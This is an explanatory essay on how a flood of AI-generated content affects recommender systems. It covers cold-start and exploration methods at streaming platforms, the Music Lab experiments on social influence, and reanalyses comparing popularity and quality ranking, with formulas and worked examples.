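# What a flood of AI-generated content does to recommender systems

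## How recommender systems decide what people see, and why abundance matters

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items each person sees on an online service, such as the albums on a streaming app's home page or the next video in a feed. Services rely on this software because their catalogues have long been too large for anyone to browse in full. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Machine Culture* that these systems change which songs and books people keep and pass on, even though they create none themselves.

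Until recently, the catalogues grew only as fast as people could make things. Generative AI models, which turn a short written request into text, pictures, sound or video, have largely removed that limit. Meanwhile, the time people spend listening, reading and watching has barely grown. "Generated content" here means works that a model produced wholly or mostly. "AI-assisted" is a better term for works where a person did most of the work.

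In *Art and the science of generative AI*, Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues (2023) asked how generative models, recommender systems and platforms affect one another, and how this changes the range of work people make and see. They thought the range could narrow or widen. Creators and ranking software both optimise for engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and replays, and this may make work more alike. But some early experiments suggested that engagement data can also make a selection of generated work more varied. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, and still list the effect of ranking software on cultural diversity as an open question.

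### One song's path to a listener

Suppose a little-known singer releases an album on Deezer, a French music streaming service, and hopes strangers will hear it. *Let's Get It Started* (Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Deezer employees, describes how the service handles new releases. The search index adds the album in real time, so anyone who types its name can play it at once. Listeners who already count the singer among their favourites get a notification and see the album at the front of a home page row headed "New releases for you". Other listeners have no reason to look for it. Hundreds of thousands of albums and tracks arrive on Deezer every week, and the row has twelve places, with up to a hundred albums behind a button.

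A recommender system first cuts the week's arrivals down to a list of candidates for each listener. Two old methods do this. Content filtering recommends items similar to what a person has already chosen, so someone who bought running shoes sees running gear. Collaborative filtering finds people whose histories overlap. If two customers like the same films and albums, it recommends a book that one of them liked to the other.

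Many current systems turn this into geometry. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give the classic form. The system stores a list of numbers $p_u$ for each user $u$ and a list $q_i$ for each item $i$, typically 20 to 100 numbers long, and predicts the user's response with the score

$$s(u,i) = p_u^{\top} q_i,$$

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With only two entries, say one for acoustic sound and one for loudness, a listener at (0.9, 0.2) and a song at (0.8, 0.1) give a score of 0.74, while the same listener and a song at (−0.5, 0.9) give −0.27. Real entries carry no such labels. The software fits them to records of what people played.

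A new song has no listening history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Until early 2023, Deezer relied on editors to pick albums for each genre once a week, and most new releases never appeared in its row of recommended new albums. Deezer replaced them with a small neural network that estimates the list of numbers that would represent an album after a week of listening. The network uses facts such as the artist and the label, plus any plays and likes from the first day. The service then recommends the albums that score highest for each listener and updates the estimates every four hours. In tests between March and May 2023, this tripled the number of different new albums that the row displayed in a week and raised the rate of clicks per display by 6%. The number of different albums that people clicked rose by only 50%, so most of the added albums received no clicks.

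How well our singer does at this stage depends a good deal on the singer's past. In *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation*, Tamm, Meehan and colleagues (2026) note that the vast majority of new tracks come from artists the system already has data on. A model that used the listening history of an artist's earlier tracks scored more than twice as high as models that had only the new track's content, on two standard measures of whether the right songs are recommended and how high they rank. Complete newcomers, human or machine, don't get this benefit because they have no listening history, and the test set left such artists out.

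The system then ranks the candidates. On YouTube Music's home page, according to *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a larger model estimates the chance of a click, the watch time and several other responses for each candidate, and a further layer combines these estimates into one ranking. A recommender system's objective is the quantity its designers build it to maximise, and on most platforms it is a blend of engagement measures. Spotify's guide to its recommendations, updated in March 2026, says that cost and revenue may also influence them, and that artists or labels can raise a song's chance of being recommended by accepting a commission on some of its streams. A platform can also measure behaviour over a longer period. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), on podcast recommendations at Spotify, measures success partly by the minutes people listen over the following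 60 days. All of these differ from stated preference, which is what people say they want or value when asked.

Each time the album appears on somebody's screen counts as one exposure, which the industry calls an "impression". Exposure is very unequal. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate score would concentrate attention, because people look mostly at the top of a list and a tiny difference in score can decide which items appear there.

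### Showings set aside for the unknown

YouTube Music continuously trains its ranker on the past four weeks of what the service displayed and how people responded. This creates a feedback loop in which songs that already have plays score well, get shown, and collect more plays, which the next version of the model learns from. The singer's album starts with no plays, which puts it at a disadvantage.

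Platforms therefore reserve some trial exposure for new items to find out how people respond to them. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google engineers set aside one slot for this on a platform with billions of users. One model selects 50 new or little-seen items for the user, and a filter removes any that have already had enough plays to compete in the ordinary slots. A fast scorer cuts the rest to ten, and the platform's main ranker picks one of them.

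The fast scorer contains the interesting part. For each item it keeps a count of showings $n$ and of good clicks $x$, a good click being one after which the person stays at least ten seconds. It treats the item's true rate of good clicks as uncertain, with the distribution

$$r_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_0 + x_i,\ \beta_0 + n_i - x_i),$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ encode what is typical of new items. It then draws one random value per item and keeps the ten highest. An item with 2 good clicks in 10 showings and one with 200 in 1,000 have the same observed rate, but the first item's draws scatter far more widely, so it will sometimes come out on top and get another chance. As showings accumulate, the scatter shrinks and luck matters less.

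In a month-long test, the slot worked as its designers intended. They split both users and items between the two arms, so an item that gained from the slot could not appear in the comparison group. About 7% more items passed 1,000 showings a day, viewing time for small providers rose 5.5%, and total time on the platform fell 0.12%. Providers also uploaded more, and the effect was still growing when the month ended. More uploads are less clearly a benefit than they seemed in 2023 if they cost nothing to make, because a slot reserved for new items then also rewards whoever can produce the most of them.

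Promoting new releases is also hard. When Ranganathan and colleagues multiplied the scores of recent releases, exposure jumped but fell back within days as other parts of the system reacted to all the times those items were shown but not clicked. Boosting the items whose predicted response was most uncertain worked better, with engagement on day-old releases up 7.75%. But adding the uncertainty estimate to the model, without using it in the ranking, had already produced a rise of 5.32% that the engineers cannot fully explain, so the boost itself may have contributed rather little.

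### Why abundance matters

Trial exposure uses up listeners' time. The economist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints at length. Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the burden falls on the person who receives the information. Simon concluded that a good information system saves its users' time by taking in more information than it puts out. By that standard, an overfull catalogue needs a recommender system, which then also decides which items get attention.

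Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, put a bound on how well it can decide. If a platform can afford $\varepsilon X$ trial viewings a day, each of which yields on average $c$ bits of information about an item's quality, and $N$ new items arrive, then

$$I_{\text{per item}} \leq \frac{c\,\varepsilon X}{N}.$$

The amount a platform can learn about each item from trial viewings is limited by users' time divided by the number of uploads. If uploads grow a hundredfold and users' time stays the same, the platform learns a hundredth as much about each one. This limit doesn't apply to information that comes from other sources. Deezer's network, for example, learns something from an album's artist and label before anyone plays it, which takes none of the listeners' attention. However, this also favours artists and labels with a track record.

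### The argument in five steps

From here one can build a case that cheap generation hands power to recommender systems:

1. Attention grows far more slowly than content, so the average exposure per item falls.
2. An item's success depends on early exposure as well as on its quality.
3. Recommender systems hand out much of that early exposure.
4. Their influence over what succeeds therefore rises as content multiplies.
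5. Whether this is good depends on whether their objectives track what audiences value and let creators earn a living.

Step 1 is close to arithmetic, but an average can mislead. If a million generated songs are added and nobody plays them, average exposure per song collapses while every working musician keeps the same audience. The first contrary view is that people ignore poor generated work, so the flood changes little. Answering it requires evidence that generated work reduces exposure for works people would otherwise have chosen. Title counts and revenue per book for self-published books on Amazon provide a test.

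Step 2 depends on cumulative advantage, in which items gain more because they are already ahead. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is black, the chance that the second is black rises to two in three. If each ball represents a play and each colour one of two equally good songs, one song can end up far ahead purely because of chance in the first few plays.

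They also recall a proof involving a second urn with no feedback, in which each ball is black with a fixed probability, chosen at random between 0 and 1 before the start. The two urns produce every possible sequence of colours with exactly the same probability, so no statistical test on such sequences can tell a lucky start from real merit. Experiments can, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a study in which arbitrary early successes, given in four different settings, raised later success by a fairly stable multiple. The Music Lab experiment tests whether this holds for songs, and how strongly, by letting the same songs compete in several separate markets.

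The evidence for step 3 is limited. De Pasquale and colleagues write that recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume, but give no figure. Spotify counts tens of billions of discoveries a month and says only that personalised recommendations play an important role in matching listeners with music. Search, notifications, friends and human editors also provide some early exposure, more of it to known artists than to unknown ones. Tests of ranking models are relevant to this step because they measure whether the software that allocates exposure treats human and machine-written text alike. Deezer's decision to keep generated music out of its recommendations shows what a platform can do by withholding exposure.

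Step 4 is an inference, and it could be wrong even if the first three steps are right. People with too much to choose from might rely on names they know and tips from friends, which would make fame more powerful but not the ranking software. The second contrary view also applies here. It holds that better recommender systems can find good work in any quantity of content, so what succeeds still reflects the audience's taste. Deezer's switch from editors to a model gives this view some support. Reanalyses of Music Lab test how much the rule for ordering a list changes what succeeds. The Netflix case tests whether better recommendations weaken the advantage of hits, and the TikTok and YouTube cases test what happens to trial exposure when uploads multiply.

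Step 5 contains two separate conditions, and a platform could meet one without the other. Twitter's ranking algorithm allows a direct comparison between what engagement selects and what users say they want. Creators' earnings also depend on engagement. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that platforms reward watch time, clicks and shares regardless of how the work was made, and that labeling generated content does not by itself change this. A song made in a minute earns as much as one that took a year if both get the same attention. Marketplaces for images and 3D models offer evidence on whether human sellers stay under those conditions. Meta, OpenAI and Spotify both supply generated content and recommend it, which gives them their own reasons to prefer one item over another.

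## The Music Lab experiment: how early popularity changes what succeeds

Publishers, record labels and television networks spend heavily on picking hits but are bad at it. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records put $2.2 million into Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. Salganik and Watts (2009) give both examples in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* and cite an estimate that major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign. The few works that do succeed outsell the average many times over. If hits are that much better than everything else, professionals should be able to recognise them in advance.

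The economist Sherwin Rosen explained the inequality in 1981. A recording by the best singer costs a listener about as much as one by an average singer and can reach everybody, so a slightly better singer can take most of the market. But Rosen assumed that buyers know who is better, and that assumption makes the failures of experts harder to understand.

Another economist, Moshe Adler, argued in 1985 that stars can emerge from among equally talented artists. He restated the case in *Stardom and Talent* (2006), arguing that many artists have enough talent for stardom, and that a few become stars because people want to consume the same art as everyone else. People enjoy a band's next song more if they know its earlier ones, and they can talk about the band with friends who also know it. They therefore benefit from picking artists whom others have already picked, so a band with a small lead,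 perhaps gained by luck, tends to extend it.

Sales figures cannot show whether a book became a hit through luck or merit, because a single sales record looks the same either way. It would help to rerun history from the day the book came out and see whether it became a hit again.

### The same 48 songs in separate worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005 it drew 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers. A participant clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

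The songs came from a hosting site with about 42,000 bands. Many had very poor audio, so the researchers sampled about 200 from the roughly 1,000 that paid for a premium page, and dropped any that had toured widely or had too many page views. Fifty-one bands agreed to take part, and the experiment used 48 songs, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. The songs had therefore passed a rough filter that an open upload site does not apply. The participants almost certainly didn't know the songs. When asked about three similar bands from the same pool, they claimed to recognise two about as often as a band the researchers had made up.

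The website randomly assigned a fifth of people to an independent group, where they saw only the names of bands and songs. It randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times each song had been downloaded so far in that world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and nobody knew that other worlds existed.

The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, shuffled for each person. In the second, with 7,192 participants, they appeared in a single column, ordered from most to least downloaded in the eight worlds and shuffled for the independent group. The ordered list made popularity easier to notice, but it also combined the effects of the download counts and a song's position on the page.

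The independent group's downloads measure how much people like each song when they can't see what others chose, which real markets never show. The 2006 paper called this "quality". Salganik and Watts later preferred "appeal", because popularity with one group of listeners doesn't necessarily mean musical merit.

### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Both measures start from a song's market share $m_i$, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. For inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists also apply to incomes. With $S$ songs it is

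$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} |m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S} m_k}.$$

If three songs have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the differences between pairs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 1.2, and the denominator is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, so $G$ is 0.2. Equal shares would give a $G$ of 0. If one song took every download, $G$ would be 0.67 with three songs and 0.98 with 48.

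Unpredictability is how far a song's share differs, on average, between two worlds. For song $i$ in $W$ worlds,

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{W}\sum_{k=j+1}^{W} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{\binom{W}{2}}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} u_i,$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the song's share in world $j$, $\binom{W}{2}$ is the number of pairs of worlds, and $U$ is the average over all songs. Here are three invented songs in three worlds:

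| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | $u_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Song B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Song C | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.07 |

Song A's share differs by 0.2 between worlds 1 and 2, by 0 between worlds 1 and 3, and by 0.2 between worlds 2 and 3, an average of 0.13. The average over the three songs is also 0.13. All three worlds have a Gini coefficient of 0.2, so the most popular song can change from one run of a market to the next even when the level of inequality stays the same.

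Worlds would differ a little even if nobody paid attention to anyone else, just as two opinion polls of 700 people differ. To measure this baseline, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice the size of a world, split it at random into two halves, and measured how much the halves differed, repeating the split 1,000 times. Only differences between worlds that exceed this baseline count as an effect of social influence.

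### What the download counts did

The download counts changed which songs people listened to. In the first experiment, according to Salganik and Watts, participants who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the song with the most downloads at the time, and about a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second, which used the ordered list, the chance was almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one in the middle. The median participant in both experiments listened to only one song.

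Success became more unequal as a result. In the first experiment, the Gini coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. Every world with an ordered list was thus more unequal than any world with a shuffled grid. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

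Unpredictability also rose. In both experiments, songs' popularity differed significantly more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The 2006 paper reports that the ordered list raised unpredictability by about another 50%, but the 2009 paper notes that this further rise is not statistically significant by common standards (p ≈ 0.06). The ordered list's effect on inequality is therefore better established than its effect on unpredictability.

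In the first experiment, "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky got 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads in the eight worlds (Salganik, 2008, *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*). The independent group downloaded it 44 times, equivalent to 22 downloads in a group the size of one world. The song's downloads in the eight worlds therefore ranged from less than half to nearly twice what its appeal would suggest.

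A song's appeal still had some effect on its success. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs varied most in market share, because a song that takes off can gain so much of it, while songs in the middle varied most in rank. Salganik and Watts infer that failure is easier to predict than success.

These results don't fit Rosen's or Adler's theory neatly. On average across the eight worlds, success rose with appeal, and more steeply near the top, as Rosen would expect. But the curve was steeper in the second experiment, so at least part of the apparent superstar effect came from people seeing one another's choices. The songs also weren't equally appealing, since some did better than others in the independent group. And Adler's reason for following the crowd is unlikely to have applied to strangers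 who had no way to discuss the songs on the site. They more likely used the counts to find songs worth hearing.

Salganik and Watts also calculated how much perfect audience research would help a record executive predict the market share of all 48 songs in one of the worlds of the second experiment. Guessing that every song gets an equal share produces a total error of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2. Knowing exactly how the independent group chose reduces the error to 0.65, or by only 16%. The two researchers admit that predicting 48 exact shares is harder than what executives usually have to do, but the result suggests why people who know their audience well still back so many failures.

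### False counts

In the original experiments, early popularity was at least partly earned, because a song usually got its first downloads from people who liked it. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested what happens when it is not earned. They started new worlds with download counts from a market that had already run. One world kept the true counts. In two others, they reversed the ranking, so that songs few people had wanted displayed high counts and appeared at the top of the list. "It Does What Its Told", by Go Mordecai, was shown with 31 downloads instead of 10. After that, new downloads added to the counts as usual.

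For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Most people follow the crowd, but a substantial minority choose what they think is best, and each such choice gives later arrivals a little more reason to do the same. Music Lab's layout may also have helped. Participants in the second experiment were slightly more likely to listen to songs at the very bottom of the list, where the inversion had put the favourites, than to those just above. A song ranked too low to be seen in a catalogue of millions doesn't get this advantage.

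The false counts also weakened the link between songs' appeal and their popularity, and people downloaded less. In Salganik's data, people averaged 1.4 downloads each in the world with true counts, 1.1 in each of the two inverted worlds, and 1.3 in an independent group that saw no counts. True counts thus seem to have helped people find songs they wanted, while false counts left them worse off than no counts. The experiment had only one world with true counts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

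The study reports 12,207 participants, but only 9,996 of them belong to this phase. The totals in Salganik's data imply that the other 2,211 also appear in the 2009 replication, so the two follow-ups are less independent than their separate publication suggests.

### A different audience

Teenagers may be unusually quick to follow their peers, so for the replication Salganik and Watts emailed 13,546 people who had taken part in an unrelated study. They ended up with 2,930 participants, who were older, more often male and more international than the earlier ones. They used the ordered list again, with two worlds and one independent group.

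The new participants had different tastes. The correlation between a song's appeal to them and its appeal to the earlier audience was only 0.37. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but now came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Even so, inequality in the two worlds was about as high as in the second experiment, and both inequality and unpredictability were again significantly higher than in the independent group.

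Success in one market was almost no help in predicting success in the other. Using the outcome of a world in the replication to predict a world in the second experiment reduced the error by 2% compared with guessing equal shares, and the reverse prediction increased it by 3%. The independent group's choices in the replication predicted the replication's worlds far better, reducing the error by 38%.

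Unpredictability was lower in the replication than in the second experiment, and Salganik and Watts suspect this is because the new participants explored more. Those who saw the counts listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, up from 3.5, and each song got about 110 listens in each world, up from about 53. With more listens, an appealing song was less likely to go unnoticed. If this explanation is right, luck should matter more when each item gets fewer trials, as might happen in a flood of new content. But the two audiences differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

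### From 48 songs to 48,000

Music Lab left out much of what shapes a real cultural market. It had no marketing, critics, radio or press, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger where these exist. People could take part only once and could not share opinions, and no new songs arrived after the start. The experiment also had no personalised recommender system, since everyone in a given world saw the same counts.

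The researchers also suspected that having so few songs weakened the effect. In 2009 Salganik and Watts asked what would happen with 48,000 songs instead of 48, but left the question open. Each world in the second experiment produced about 2,500 listens in total. With 48,000 songs, that many listens would leave at least 94% of the catalogue unheard, regardless of quality. Real services have far more listeners, but the share of the catalogue that can be heard still depends on the ratio of listens to songs.

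How much further inequality and luck would rise has to be measured, but no experiment appears to have varied the number of items while keeping the rest of the market the same. *Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) comes closest, with a market of only ten songs. Its 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, listened in computer labs to American hits of 1968 that were unfamiliar to almost all of them. Each could choose up to two songs, which the researchers bought for them at €0.99 apiece. Some participants saw how often an earlier control group had downloaded each song, while others saw star ratings or a recommendation. None of these signals significantly changed the songs' market shares.

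A scrolling list that showed only three songs at a time, with the control group's favourites first, shifted the distribution of listens about three times as far from the control group's as the other signals did. Antenore and colleagues conclude that people follow the crowd when exploring for themselves takes too much effort. Exploring took little effort in this experiment, where supervised participants had ten songs to choose from and spent about 17 minutes on the site.

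This is consistent with the suspicion that fewer items mean less influence, but it's weak evidence. The students were choosing carefully among proven hits in a supervised room. More importantly, the download counts never changed during the experiment, so a song that gained a download didn't look more popular to the next student, and cumulative advantage couldn't build up.

A later experiment added a steady supply of new items, which Music Lab lacked, and those items were AI-generated. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, invited visitors to a website to vote for pictures of imaginary animals that an image model had made by blending real species. Visitors could also create their own animals, which joined the competition. At any moment a visitor could choose among 60 pictures, including up to 30 of the top-ranked in that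 visitor's world and the 30 newest. In half of the 16 worlds, the site showed vote counts and enlarged the pictures with the most votes.

Visible popularity again made success more unequal and less predictable. It raised the Gini coefficient by 0.08, from about 0.62. That baseline was high partly because some of the supposedly independent worlds still listed pictures in order of votes, so earlier voters influenced later ones through position alone. Only 549 people voted, far fewer than planned, and the researchers changed their preregistered measure of unpredictability. The result is best read as support for Music Lab's main finding in another medium, rather than as a precise estimate.

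The experiment also recorded the features of the winning animals, which is harder to do with songs. In most worlds without visible votes, the winners had a head, eyes and a nose, and often looked rather like dogs. In several of the worlds with visible votes, the winners were mostly underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head. The winning animals in these worlds were also more varied on average. How much the worlds differed depends on which of three statistical measures one uses, but early votes for an odd kind of animal could evidently make that kind popular across a whole world.

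## Ranking by popularity or by quality: reanalyses of Music Lab

In Music Lab's second experiment, nobody saw a sorted list without download counts, so the effect of a leading song's high count can't be separated from the effect of its place at the top. The first experiment, with its shuffled grid, shows that counts alone have some effect. Salganik and colleagues attributed the extra inequality in the second experiment to a stronger social signal, but the sorting itself might have caused much of it. The two follow-ups, one with false counts and one with an older audience, have the same problem, since Salganik's notes on the data describe the same arrangement for both.

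The difference matters for recommender systems because a platform can hide its counts, but it has to put something first.

### What the top of the list is worth

In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) measured the two effects separately. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each 12 cents to look through 100 science stories and vote for the important ones. Participants saw each story's title and summary and could click through to the full text.

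One group saw the stories in a fresh random order, without vote counts. Every story therefore turned up all over the list, which let Hogg and Lerman estimate how much attention each place gets and how attractive each story is. Their model gives the chance that a person votes for story $s$ in place $p$ as

$$\rho(s,p) = r_s\, v_p,$$

where $v_p$ is the chance that the person looks at that place and $r_s$ is the chance that someone who looks at the story votes for it. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. This extra attention, which has nothing to do with a story's merits, is the position effect.

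Other groups saw vote counts, with the stories either in a fixed order or sorted by most recent vote first. Hogg and Lerman compared the actual votes with what the model predicted from appeal and position alone. Relative to that prediction, stories with counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratio was about four for position and three for appeal, so position had roughly twice as strong an effect as the counts. The figure for counts is the least certain of the three, because only 165 of about 81,000 showings fell in the top quarter of the range.

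The counts made success more unequal, but they didn't make two runs of the same market differ significantly more. With only two runs of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The order of the stories had a clearer effect on whether appealing stories won. When the latest vote decided the order, the correlation between a story's appeal and its votes was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. In the fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them.

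### Trying and then buying

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed Music Lab's data by splitting each download into two decisions. A listener first chose a song to try, knowing only its title, band, position on the screen and perhaps its download count. After hearing the song, the listener decided whether to download it. The download counts affected the first decision but not the second. Songs with attractive titles were no more likely to please the people who tried them.

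Krumme and colleagues then built a simulation based on these two steps, and it closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the real experiments. When they extended it to 100,000 listens, compared with about 2,500 in one world of the real second experiment, unpredictability fell by only about a third. In simulations without social influence, it almost disappeared. More listeners alone apparently don't undo the effects of early chance in a market sorted by popularity.

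Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2016), in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets*, asked what would happen if the site sorted its list differently. They call sorting by downloads an "implicit but critical design choice" in Music Lab. Their model has three ingredients:

- An item's appeal $A_i$ is how strongly it attracts people before they try it. This is narrower than Salganik and Watts's use of the word, which covered both decisions.
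- Its quality $q_i$ is the chance that someone who tries it then buys it.
- The visibility $v_p$ of a place in the list is how readily people try whatever is there.

If item $i$ stands in place $\sigma_i$ and has $d_i$ purchases so far, the chance that the next visitor tries it is

$$P(\text{try } i) = \frac{v_{\sigma_i}(A_i + d_i)}{\sum_{j} v_{\sigma_j}(A_j + d_j)}.$$

Suppose two songs both have an appeal of 1, and the top place is twice as visible as the second. The song at the top has three purchases and the other has none. The first song's weight is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 and the second's is 1 × (1 + 0) = 1, so eight visitors in nine try the first. Each visitor who tries it buys it with probability $q_i$, and every purchase adds 1 to $d_i$, which makes the next visitor more likely to try that song.

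Popularity ranking sorts items by $d_i$, while quality ranking sorts them by $q_i$. Under quality ranking, the item most likely to satisfy people who try it comes first, even if few have bought it.

### The urn behind the model

Visitors who buy nothing leave the market unchanged, so the mathematics can skip them. Writing $a_i$ for $A_i + d_i$, the chance that the next purchase is item $i$ is

$$\frac{v_i a_i q_i}{\sum_j v_j a_j q_j},$$

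where $v_i$ now stands for the visibility of the item's current place.

If all items have the same quality and position makes no difference, $v$ and $q$ cancel out. The chance then depends only on $a_i$, and each purchase adds one to it, just as each draw from the urn of red and black balls adds a ball of the same colour. Van Hentenryck and colleagues note that the final market shares of equally good items are random and follow a beta distribution. If two items each start with an appeal of 1, every split of the market is equally likely. If both start with an appeal of 100, the first few purchases matter much less, and each item's final share will usually be between 43% and 57%.

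Quality ranking changes the urn. The best item stays in the most visible place, so it has both the highest $v$ and the highest $q$. Van Hentenryck and colleagues count $a_i v_i q_i$ balls for each item, and each purchase of item $i$ adds $v_i q_i$ more, so the best item's colour gets the largest addition. Over many purchases the randomness averages out, and a smooth equation describes each item's share $x_i$ of the total appeal and purchases:

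$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big(v_i q_i - \sum_j v_j q_j x_j\Big).$$

A share grows if the item's $v_i q_i$ is above the market's weighted average and shrinks if it is below. Comparing the best item, number 1, with any other item $k$ gives

$$\ln\frac{x_1(t)}{x_k(t)} = \ln\frac{x_1(0)}{x_k(0)} + t\,(v_1 q_1 - v_k q_k).$$

Starting appeal appears only in the constant first term on the right, while the second term grows without limit. The best item therefore ends up with the whole market, even if its title is dull and it starts slowly.

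Popularity ranking gives no such guarantee, because an item's place depends on its past sales. Van Hentenryck and colleagues ran simulations based on Music Lab in which visibility ranged from 0.8 at the top of the list to 0.2 in the least visible place. A song that pleases 30% of those who try it has a product $v_i q_i$ of 0.24 at the top, while one that pleases 90% has a product of 0.18 in the least visible place. If the two songs had similar appeal and past sales, the worse one would outsell the better one and so keep its place.

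They ran each simulated market 400 times, with 50 songs and 20,000 trials. Under quality ranking, the best song always got the most downloads, even when the best songs had the least appealing titles. Under popularity ranking, the same song's downloads varied widely from run to run.

A complete monopoly can take extremely long to arrive, though. If the runner-up's $v_i q_i$ is 80% of the leader's, the runner-up's $a_i$ grows about 250-fold in the time the leader's grows a thousandfold, so both would still be selling.

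### Why the best next step can be a mistake

*Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) shows how to efficiently compute what it calls the performance ranking, the list that gives the next visitor the highest chance of buying something. This ranking takes account of appeal and past sales as well as quality, so it sometimes puts a mediocre item with a catchy title above the best one.

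This can backfire over time. In the simulations that Van Hentenryck and colleagues ran, quality ranking led to more downloads than performance ranking when the best songs had the least appealing titles. A small set of invented numbers, with three songs and two visitors, shows how this can happen. Suppose the top place is twice as visible as the other two, which are equally visible:

| | Appeal | Quality |
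|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.1 | 1 |
| Song B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Song C | 0.7 | 0 |

With A at the top, the three weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The chance of a sale is (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.3, or 0.308. With B at the top, the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, and the chance is 0.5 / 1.6, or 0.313. Performance ranking therefore puts B first.

But a sale of A is worth more to the platform later. It raises A's weight elevenfold, and everyone who tries A buys it. After a sale of A, the second visitor's chance of buying something is 0.73, while after a sale of B it is about 0.4. Putting A first makes a sale of A more than twice as likely:

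| Expected purchases | First visitor | Second visitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality ranking | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.693 |
| Best at each step | 0.313 | 0.364 | 0.677 |

Quality ranking doesn't always do best in such comparisons. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that, with the visibilities in their simulations, it can lead to as little as a quarter of the best list's sales in a single step. Its advantage comes over later steps, as the crowd's choices build on good items.

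### The ranking rule tried on readers

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested these predictions on 1,621 unpaid volunteers recruited through Google advertisements. Each volunteer saw ten stories about scientific breakthroughs, opened one, and chose whether to recommend it. The researchers divided the volunteers into 16 separate worlds of about 100 people and used each of four rules in four worlds. Under two of the rules, a bar beside each story showed its number of recommendations relative to that of the most recommended story.

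| Rule | Counts visible | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality ranking | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality ranking | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random order | No | 19% | 0.35 |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare, because both groups saw counts and only the order differed. Popularity ranking made success significantly less predictable. A different story won in each of its four worlds, and in two of them the winner was the first story recommended, despite its low quality. Under quality ranking with counts, two stories of similar quality won two worlds each.

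This suggests that following the crowd doesn't by itself make success arbitrary. The ranking rule also matters a lot. By changing it, a platform could make success depend more or less on luck, even with the same catalogue, audience and visible counts.

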